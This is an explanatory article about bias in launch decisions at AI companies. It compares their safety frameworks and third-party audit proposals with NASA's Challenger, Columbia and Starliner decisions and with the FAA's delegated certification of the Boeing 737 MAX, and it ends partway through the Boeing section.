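# Safeguards against biased launch decisions in AI companies: independent evaluation, post-mortems and exclusion for conflicts of interest

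## How launch decisions become biased and what the three safeguards do

A launch decision is the choice of whether to release, deploy or fly a system. The people who make it usually know the system best, and they usually gain if the launch goes ahead. Space agencies, aircraft makers and drug companies have faced this situation for decades. AI companies now face it with every new model, and the dangers they test for include a model helping a novice make a biological weapon.

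People in these fields have tried three safeguards against the resulting bias. In independent evaluation, the people who assess risk do not answer to, depend on or profit from those whose work they assess. A post-mortem is a structured analysis, after a failure or a finished project, of what people decided, what evidence they used and what should change. Recusal means that anyone with a conflict of interest withdraws or is excluded from the decision. A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that could sway a person's judgement.

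### A launch meeting

An imaginary AI company holds a meeting to decide whether to release a new model. The participants are the chief executive, the head of the research group that trained the model, a product manager who has promised customers a date, a lawyer, and the head of the safety team that ran the tests. Their evidence is roughly what OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists: automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities, attempts by human experts to provoke harmful behaviour, advice from specialists, and sometimes an expensive third-party evaluation.

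No single number settles whether a model is safe enough to launch. A low score on some tests can rule out a given level of danger, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI also treats any one-off measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because later techniques may improve the same model's performance. The company's final determination reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Aviation and nuclear power use a more rigorous method, the safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described that level of rigour as an aspiration for AI. The launch question also comes up more than once per model, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal use and public release.

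Everyone at a launch meeting has something to gain from approving the product. Most of them own shares or options that will be worth more if it succeeds. The product manager's bonus may depend on the launch date, the researchers want credit for their work, and the chief executive is worried that a rival could release first. Even the head of safety, whose job is to find problems, needs to stay on good terms with these colleagues. The sums can be large. *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders's essay about his three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, describes agreements that threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI has since taken steps to withdraw those terms. The customers and members of the public who would suffer most from a failure are not at the meeting.

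### Two faults

This meeting can lead to a bad launch in two ways. The decision-maker may estimate the risk correctly and go ahead because most of the harm would fall on other people. Or they may care a lot about those people but sincerely underestimate the risk.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two. Suppose a launch gains 1 unit and a failure loses 20. If p is the chance of failure, launching is worthwhile on average when 20p is less than 1, which means a risk below 5%. If the person who decides collects the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the loss, they lose 5 from a failure, so launching is worthwhile for them up to a risk of 20%. If they also estimate the risk at half its true value, they mistake a 40% risk for 20% and will launch at true risks of up to 40%.

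| Decision-maker | Launches up to a true risk of | Average result for everyone at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bears the whole loss, estimates correctly | 5% | 0 |
| Bears the whole loss, halves the risk | 10% | −1 |
| Bears a quarter of the loss, estimates correctly | 20% | −3 |
| Bears a quarter of the loss, halves the risk | 40% | −7 |

The effects of bearing only part of the loss and misjudging the risk multiply. If G is the gain, L is the loss, s is the share of the loss that the decision-maker bears, and k is the ratio of the estimated risk to the true risk p, the launch goes ahead whenever p is below G/(s × k × L). The same reasoning applies when the decision-maker receives only part of the gain, because only the ratio between the two shares matters. An engineer who receives a hundredth of the gain and bears a four-hundredth of the loss has the same 20% limit as an owner with all of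 the gain and a quarter of the loss.

Fixing one fault leaves the other in place. If courts made the company pay for all the harm it caused, the limit in the example would fall from 40% to 10%, still double what it should be. If the company instead estimated the risk perfectly, the limit would fall only to 20%. Which fault matters more in practice is open to dispute. Saunders expects the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated the risk or didn't believe in it, rather than from someone who calculated it and ignored it because they wouldn't be liable. If he is right, penalties will help less than better estimates.

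Saunders also tentatively suggests that a company should launch a risky system only when the benefits look perhaps ten times as large as the harms, to allow for errors in the calculation. In the example, the person with both faults would otherwise launch at risks of up to 40%, but under this rule stops at 4%, just below the correct limit of 5%. The wide margin can help when a company doesn't know how biased a decision-maker is, but it makes an unbiased one stop at 0.5% and reject every launch with a risk between 0.5% and 5%, all of which would have done more good than harm.

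### How honest people come to underestimate a risk

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. In one mock-lawsuit experiment, pairs of people received the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and each person knew that the other had the same information. Those who took the motorcyclist's side still expected a higher award than those who took the driver's. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attributed this kind of bias to selective evaluation of information. They also reported that it caused negotiations to fail and that debiasing the bargainers reduced the failures.

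At the launch meeting, selective evaluation might mean accepting a reassuring test at face value while searching an alarming one for flaws in its method. Every criticism of the alarming test may be fair, but nobody has checked the reassuring test for similar flaws.

People with a conflict of interest generally believe what they say. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that participants' public statements were consistent with their private judgements, and that their bias persisted even when they had clear incentives to be objective. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used the name "moral seduction" for their account of why professionals so often fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A decision-maker's sincerity is therefore poor evidence of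 sound judgement, and rules against lying will miss most of the problem.

In groupthink, a close group drifts towards agreement because nobody wants to be the one who objects. Each member takes the others' silence to mean they have no doubts. A group of five can therefore approve a launch unanimously even though four of them are uneasy and the group already has the information that should have stopped it.

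Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it. It is especially harmful where failures are rare or a matter of luck. A company that launches three times, each with a true failure risk of 20%, has a 51% chance of seeing no failures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Its managers then see their clean record as a good reason to relax when they decide on the fourth launch.

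### Which fault each safeguard treats

An independent evaluator with no reason to want a launch should estimate the risk more accurately, which moves k in the formula towards 1. But evaluation doesn't change the decision-maker's stake. Someone who bears only a quarter of the loss can accept an accurate report that puts the risk at 15% and still decide to launch.

Post-mortems also help correct the risk estimate, but slowly, because they depend on a record of forecasts and results. If a team repeatedly estimates a 10% risk and one launch in five goes wrong, somebody who compares the two will eventually notice. A useful post-mortem has to reconstruct what people knew at the time, and the reviews have to include launches that went well. Otherwise they are prone to outcome bias, which means judging decisions by how they turned out. Companies mostly look back when something has gone wrong, as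 OpenAI did after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. OpenAI provides for a retrospective after a safety incident "if needed". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes somewhat further. In periodic risk reports, the company must explain how much danger its models pose and why that is acceptable. It must also revisit decisions made between reports to deploy a model internally, whether or not anything went wrong. It assesses whether those decisions still look reasonable in light of new information, so some hindsight still affects the review.

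Before the decision, a team can also hold a premortem, in which the members imagine that the project has failed and list the reasons. This makes objecting part of the task, so the four uneasy people in the groupthink example would no longer have to raise their doubts unprompted.

Recusal is the safeguard that removes personal stakes from the launch decision. It should also improve the estimate of the launch's effects, because personal stakes motivate biased reasoning. A person who neither gains nor loses from the launch has no private reason to favor either outcome, and so can decide based on the public's gains and losses. Disclosing a conflict while letting the person stay is easier, but some laboratory experiments found that disclosure made advisers more biased.

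Strict recusal at an AI company would exclude almost everyone who understands the model, because almost all of them own part of the company. Outside audits face a similar problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for such audits at the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that many experts in the field hold equity in AI companies and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Saunders proposes that, at a minimum, people without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision. He also includes non-financial conflicts. In his view, people who have put years into building something and making it safe "can't be trusted to really think critically" about what could go wrong. By that standard, the head of the safety team has a conflict of interest even if they own no shares.

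### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator can be independent of the company in one respect and still depend on it in another, so it helps to ask about pay, reporting line, information and social ties separately.

Pay is the most familiar conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and that auditing firms not rely on any one client for a material part of their revenue. Other professions typically set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor who specialises in frontier AI companies may be unable to stay below it because there are so few of them, and the proposal leaves the right figure open. The proposal also says that payment must not depend on the findings, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this rule does not go far enough. An auditor on a fixed fee still hopes for next year's contract,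 and the company chooses who gets it. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the audited firms no longer choose their auditors.

An evaluator's reporting line consists of the people who can promote, overrule or dismiss them. An internal safety team is not independent in this respect, however honest its members are, because its head answers, directly or indirectly, to the executive who wants to launch. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit units too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own, though some companies call these units independent because they sit outside the product teams.

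Independence of information concerns what the evaluator can find out without the company's help. An outsider with no ties to the company may still know far less about the risk than the company's own safety team if they can test only the public product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see non-public material, including the inner workings of models, governance records and interviews with staff. They also want auditors to run tests that the company can't watch or influence, so that it cannot prepare a model for them. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

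Social ties are the hardest to regulate. Anthropic excludes external reviewers who have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company, which it defines as family, romantic partners and people who share a home. The same rule applies to everyone above the reviewer in their own organisation's reporting chain. The definition leaves out friends and former colleagues, yet experiments that Moore and colleagues published in 2010 suggest that affiliation with an interested party is enough to shift a person's judgement. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Where that would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it.

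These kinds of independence can conflict. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff, gains information but loses some distance, because months of contact with staff create social ties. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced four such arrangements in November 2026, accordingly combines a secure on-site workplace with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

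### Why a second reviewer may add little

A company that distrusts one review can order another. The second review helps more if the two reviewers make different mistakes, and this matters more than the second reviewer's skill.

Suppose 10% of proposed launches have a serious flaw and each reviewer misses 30% of flaws. With one reviewer, 3% of proposed launches are flawed and still pass. If a second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, both miss the same flaw 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and the share drops to 0.9%. If the two always miss the same flaws, the share stays at 3%.

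For the cases in between, let m be each reviewer's chance of missing a flaw and ρ (rho) the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The chance that both miss is

m² + ρm(1−m).

The m² term is the chance that both reviewers miss a flaw if their misses are independent. The other term is the covariance of the two misses, which adds to that chance because the misses tend to happen together. At a correlation of 0.5, the sum is 0.09 + 0.105, or 19.5%, and flawed launches that pass both reviewers make up 1.95% of the total. Once the first reviewer has missed a flaw, the second misses it 65% of the time instead of 30%.

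A less able reviewer with different blind spots can therefore be more useful than a second expert from the same school of thought. If the less able reviewer misses 60% of flaws, twice as many as the first reviewer, and their misses are independent, together they miss 18% of flaws. Then 1.8% of all launches are flawed and pass, slightly less than the 1.95% with two reviewers as good as the first whose misses correlate at 0.5.

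Reviewers of AI models have many reasons to think alike. They may have trained in the same few research groups, use the same tests, and rely on the same company documents. A rule about shareholdings doesn't address these similarities, so two reviewers can meet every financial condition and still miss the same problems. Brundage and colleagues argue for a large and varied pool of auditors partly because it supports a range of methods and makes a single point of failure less likely.

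### Advice and veto

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a launch stops when a reviewer finds a flaw. That is true if the reviewer has a binding veto, but a decision-maker may set aside a reviewer's advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Saunders objected to an early version of this arrangement because the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough and could override the group.

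Giving reviewers an advisory role instead of a veto can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. The two reviewers in the earlier example, whose misses are independent, together catch flaws in 9.1% of all launches and overlook flaws in 0.9%. If their findings are only advice, and the chief executive overrides one warning in four, a further 2.3% of launches go ahead with a known flaw. That brings the total to about 3.2%, which is worse than the 3% that a single reviewer with a veto would let through.

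Anthropic combines the two forms. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether a launch can proceed, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. But both bodies must give explicit approval when the case for launching relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. A veto is sensible here because, although the argument may be correct, any company that wants to launch can make it, and a decision-maker engaged in motivated reasoning will easily believe it.

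Vetoes can also block sound launches. If each of two independent reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound launches, and either can stop one, the company loses 19% of its sound launches. A veto-holder who shares in none of the gain is also biased towards objecting, because they lose nothing if a useful product never launches, while a failure they approved could end their career.

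## NASA's launch reviews before and after two shuttle disasters

NASA's reviews of space shuttle launches gave its contractors something close to a veto. Before each flight, the companies responsible for major parts of the shuttle certified in writing that those parts were ready, and then managers at successively higher levels of NASA reviewed the case for launching. The night before Challenger's last flight, one contractor advised a delay. A senior NASA engineer disagreed but said he would not launch against that advice. The contractor then reversed it. The next morning, 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

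### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments, with pairs of rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, established that the disaster began when a joint in the right-hand booster failed. The commission also took testimony from the people who had argued about those joints the evening before the launch.

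That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah had learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). Cold makes rubber O-rings harder and slower to close a gap. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and that flight had also shown the worst leak of hot gas past the first ring. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the recovered boosters, told the Rogers Commission that the grease between the rings had turned black as coal.

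At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's staff joined a conference call with NASA managers at the launch site in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which oversaw the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F. When NASA asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his view, he said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

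NASA managers objected. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him, but he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. They also argued, reasonably, that temperature did not seem to distinguish good flights from bad ones, since a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot past a ring. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not.

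The case for waiting was stronger than anyone on the call realised, and the data showing this were already in NASA's and Thiokol's files. The discussion compared only the flights with O-ring damage. The Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights in its chapter on the history of the joint. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after the fact.

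Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and kept the line muted for about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both men gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed on a case for launching. They reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much material as it ever had and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed.

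When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had already done all he could and that managers had the right to decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call, but NASA's managers told him it was not his concern.

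In his testimony, Lund attributed his change of mind to a reversal in the burden of proof. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He noticed the change only days later. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have met this standard, because they would have had to prove that the seals would fail, and five of the seals held even on Challenger.

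The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Doubt stops a launch if its supporters must show that it is safe, but not if its opponents must show that it is dangerous. An engineer who estimates a one-in-five chance of disaster has an excellent reason to wait, but may be unable to prove that the launch is dangerous.

The officials with the final say never heard about the argument. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, considered it a booster problem that they had resolved at their own level. When they telephoned the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 p.m., they discussed rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director later testified that he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F if he had known, though this was easier to say after the disaster.

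### Normalization of deviance

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that the pressure had influenced him much, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Many people nevertheless believed that managers had understood the danger and risked other people's lives to keep to a schedule.

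The sociologist Diane Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct, and early press coverage led her to expect malpractice at NASA, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded otherwise. She called what she found the normalization of deviance, where "deviance" means a departure from how the design should behave, not bad conduct.

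NASA came to accept O-ring damage flight by flight. The designers expected no damage to the O-rings. When a booster came back with some, engineers investigated, found an explanation and a safety margin, and formally classed the risk as acceptable. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement, and they came to expect that amount of damage. When a later flight had slightly worse damage, they repeated the process, starting from what they now considered normal. Each step was small and documented. After particularly bad damage in 1985, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Even the chart Boisjoly used to argue against launching Challenger included the rationale for continuing to fly after earlier damage.

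If the managers were gambling, they knew the risk was high, but in Vaughan's account they thought it was low. Penalties do little to prevent such an honest mistake, but a colleague who still remembers the original standard might catch it.

The evidence does not clearly settle which explanation is right. Aldrich found that the boosters' managers had stopped reporting O-ring erosion as an anomaly, and that later readiness reviews mentioned it only briefly. This would look much the same whether they had come to see erosion as normal or were hiding it. Vaughan's explanation is more plausible given the stakes, since losing a shuttle would have harmed these managers far more than a delay, and cynical managers should therefore have waited. But her account explains the preceding years better than the night before the launch. By then Thiokol's engineers no longer thought the risk was normal, and their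 managers overrode them under pressure from a customer. The gradual acceptance of erosion and the conflict of interest probably both contributed.

### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, created a safety office at its headquarters and resumed flights in 1988. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam came off its external fuel tank and knocked a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

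The original specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam onto the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) documents foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. The shuttles came home with damaged tiles, technicians repaired them, and NASA came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece of foam dented one of the boosters. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later struck Columbia. NASA launched the next two missions, including Columbia's last, before it had finished working out why the foam had come off.

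While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessing the strike wanted military satellites or telescopes to take pictures of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests, none of which succeeded. The mission management team's chair looked for someone with a formal requirement for the images, found nobody, and ended the effort. As before the Challenger launch, the engineers who were worried had to prove that the situation was unsafe. They were in a worse position than Boisjoly had been, because they needed the pictures to show that the wing was damaged, and the managers wanted evidence of damage before they would ask for pictures.

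The Board compared the two accidents and concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the first. The safety staff who were meant to check the shuttle programme depended on it for much of their funding. According to Warwick's account of the findings in *Flight International*, NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. Vigilance had increased after Challenger but then faded, and the Board had no confidence that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance".

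### How lucky escapes change judgement

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied one way such vigilance might fade. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked business students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge Chris, a fictional manager in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft. Under time pressure, Chris had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Participants read one of three versions, with the same decisions but different outcomes. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, and the spacecraft survived only because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost.

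Participants rated Chris's decision-making about as highly after the near-miss as after the trouble-free mission, and considerably lower after the loss. They treated the near-miss as a success even though it had revealed a real flaw.

Another experiment tested whether near-misses also affect what people do next. Participants controlled a Mars rover and had to choose whether to drive on. They learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe storm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on carried a 38% chance of disaster. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

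The participants who drove on had become willing to accept more risk, even though they agreed that the probability was still 40%. Surviving several storms would have been evidence that storms are not so bad if nobody knew how dangerous they were, but the participants had been given the probability.

Engineers rarely know the probability of failure in advance, so a good record should count as some evidence. But at the usual 95% confidence level, Mulloy's 24 successful flights rule out only a risk above roughly 12% per flight. A shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on every flight would still get through 24 of them about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴). None of those flights had taken place at temperatures anywhere near 26°F.

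These missions were imaginary and the participants had nothing at stake, so statistical studies of real launch records are a better guide to whether organisations learn from failure. There is also some encouraging evidence that the effect depends on how people describe the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when the description of a near-miss drew attention to how close the harm had come. For example, people are reassured when a hurricane misses their house, but they are more likely to buy insurance if it drops a tree on a neighbour's car.

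### A technical authority outside the programme

The Columbia Board proposed taking certain decisions away from the people responsible for the schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said in Warwick's account. The Board wanted an independent technical authority to have complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and over waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting those requirements.

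The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's recommendations, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, correspond closely to what had gone wrong. An independent technical authority alone would grant waivers, so a manager like Mulloy could no longer waive his own constraint. It would decide what counted as an anomaly, which would have kept O-ring erosion in the reports that reached Aldrich. It would also verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

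NASA also opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. The Center brings in specialists from inside and outside the agency to run their own tests and analyses on difficult problems, so a dissenting engineer can go there for data. Boisjoly had been trying since October 1985 to get measurements of how quickly cold O-rings sprang back, and he still did not have enough when he argued against launching Challenger the following January.

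Under the system NASA eventually adopted, engineering and safety officials have their own reporting lines outside the programmes and can take a disagreement up to the administrator, who heads the agency and makes the final decision.

That arrangement had a public test in June 2006, at the readiness review for STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA had removed one large section of foam from the tank, but smaller foam ramps that covered metal brackets could still break off. Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, both recorded "no-go" and wanted a redesign first. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue flight came, so the danger was mainly to the vehicle. He also thought a long delay would crowd the remaining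 flights before the shuttle's retirement in 2010 and create worse schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor kept their objections on the record but accepted his point about the crew and did not appeal.

The shuttle Discovery flew in July and landed safely. Treating that as proof that Griffin was right would be outcome bias. The chance of a safe flight is 99% if the risk of losing the shuttle is 1%, and 90% if the risk is 10%. These chances are so close that the landing is almost no evidence of which risk was nearer the truth.

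The STS-121 review was much better than the one in 1986. The agency's most senior technical officials objected, their objections reached the person who decided, and he had to answer them in public with reasons that others could check. The remedy worked as a way of getting bad news to the top. But the Board had wanted an authority that controlled the waivers, and here the technical officials' "no-go" was only advisory.

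### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which buys these flights, wanted two companies with different spacecraft so that the agency could still fly astronauts if one spacecraft had a fault. SpaceX's capsule began regular flights in 2020. Starliner first carried a crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward or fully control its direction. The capsule docked after flight controllers and the crew recovered four of the thrusters.

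In February 2025, NASA chartered an independent team to investigate the crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner, and it published the team's report a year later with some passages redacted. The team interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Its findings, as described in The Space Review's *We failed them*, resemble in many ways what Vaughan found in her study of the Challenger launch. Tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed test flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues".

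Post-mortems had not stopped this. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), a letter to staff, NASA's current administrator wrote that investigations of the earlier flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a failure as an unexplained anomaly, and that in some cases they got even the immediate cause wrong.

People working on Starliner were under a lot of pressure to launch. Isaacman counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts, and wrote that witnesses commonly believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the launch date was at most six months away, so people spent about two-thirds of that time preparing for an imminent launch. The programme's goal of having two working spacecraft gave its managers a conflict of interest, even if they owned no shares in Boeing. NASA now accepts that this goal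 influenced engineering and operational decisions.

By then, NASA had had technical authorities outside its programmes for well over a decade, but their formal independence did not give them the information they needed. The agency had deliberately taken a hands-off approach to commercial spacecraft, and Isaacman wrote that this left it without the knowledge to certify Starliner with confidence. Aviation regulators that rely on a manufacturer's own staff have had the same problem.

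Once the capsule was docked, NASA had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should come home in it. The Space Review reported that some of those interviewed felt NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. Lund had made the same complaint 38 years earlier. One person described voicing an opposing view as "pushing a rock uphill", and others remembered yelling in meetings. Officials gave a milder account at the time. In The Space Review's 2024 coverage, the manager of the Commercial Crew Program described a "tense technical discussion" and denied that it was a shouting match. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, recalled that when he asked people if they had enough data for a good decision, most wanted more work.

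The people who wanted to wait got more time, and NASA's officials eventually agreed unanimously to bring Starliner back empty. Compared with the Challenger decision in 1986, this was a clear success for them. But waiting was also easier in 2024 because NASA could send its astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule, while Challenger's managers saw no alternative to their shuttle except delay. The goal of having two spacecraft had biased the decision to launch Starliner, but having a second one made the cautious decision about the return possible.

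Starliner landed safely in September 2024, but one of the crew module's thrusters failed during the descent. The investigators found that losing the one remaining backup would have killed anyone on board. Someone who knew only about the safe landing might have thought NASA too cautious.

NASA was slow to treat Starliner's problems as a near-disaster. Its rules call for declaring a "Type A mishap", the most serious category, when damage exceeds $2 million or a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. Starliner had met both conditions, with costs a hundred times the threshold, but NASA declared no mishap. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation influenced that choice, and that the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. A declaration would have made the safety office responsible for the investigation. According to *Safety panel says NASA should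 have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, NASA's outside safety advisers also blamed the lack of a declaration for a long period in which it was unclear who was responsible for the risk and who could make decisions.

Those advisers were slow to reach this view. Their previous annual report had commended NASA's handling of the mission, according to Tribou's *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. NASA did not declare the mishap until February 2026, and the panel now wants the agency to require timely declarations. If Tinsley and her colleagues are right, the label is useful because it makes people remember how close the flight came to disaster.

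The incentive that the investigators criticised is still there. Isaacman still argues, correctly, that the United States benefits from having more than one way to get crews into orbit, but that same argument helped to distort the decision to launch Starliner. He has at least removed some of the time pressure by refusing to set another series of target dates that NASA can't meet. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reported that Starliner will not carry astronauts again until 2028 because the safety redesigns will take that long.

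## Reviewers paid by those they review: Boeing and the Gujarat audits

NASA's officials on Starliner were independent of Boeing but knew too little about its spacecraft. Many of the people who review Boeing's airliners on the government's behalf are Boeing employees, so they know the aircraft well but are not independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Four economists and the state regulator then ran a trial in which they changed these rules for half of the plants and compared the two groups.

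### Delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design with a type certificate, and issues each plane an airworthiness certificate at the end of production to confirm that it is safe to operate. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets approved manufacturers do part of this work, including many of the checks that a new design meets FAA rules.

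Hundreds of Boeing employees do this work as the FAA's "authorized representatives". In that role they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests instead of Boeing's, but Boeing still pays them and manages their careers.

A regulator has good reasons to delegate. It would struggle to hire enough specialists to follow every part of an airliner's design, and Boeing's staff already have the inside information. The FAA (2025) also says letting Boeing issue certificates gives FAA inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly.

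### How MCAS passed review

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, updating a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Two sensors measured the angle at which the plane met the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly during a normal flight.

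Much of the public evidence about how this design was approved comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

According to an internal email from June 2013, Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function of the plane, partly to avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. One of the authorized representatives agreed to the plan. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical. The FAA examines safety-critical systems more closely, so this mistake reduced the chance that anyone there would discover it.

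Boeing had evidence that MCAS was dangerous. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA this test result, and the rules did not require it to. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes two years later. His colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and he did not take them to the FAA.

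A reviewer with inside knowledge had found the flaw, but the agency he represented never heard about it. Similarly, NASA's senior officials had not heard about the argument over Challenger's O-rings.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, summarised in AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limitations in that process had left a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would therefore have done little to prevent the crashes.

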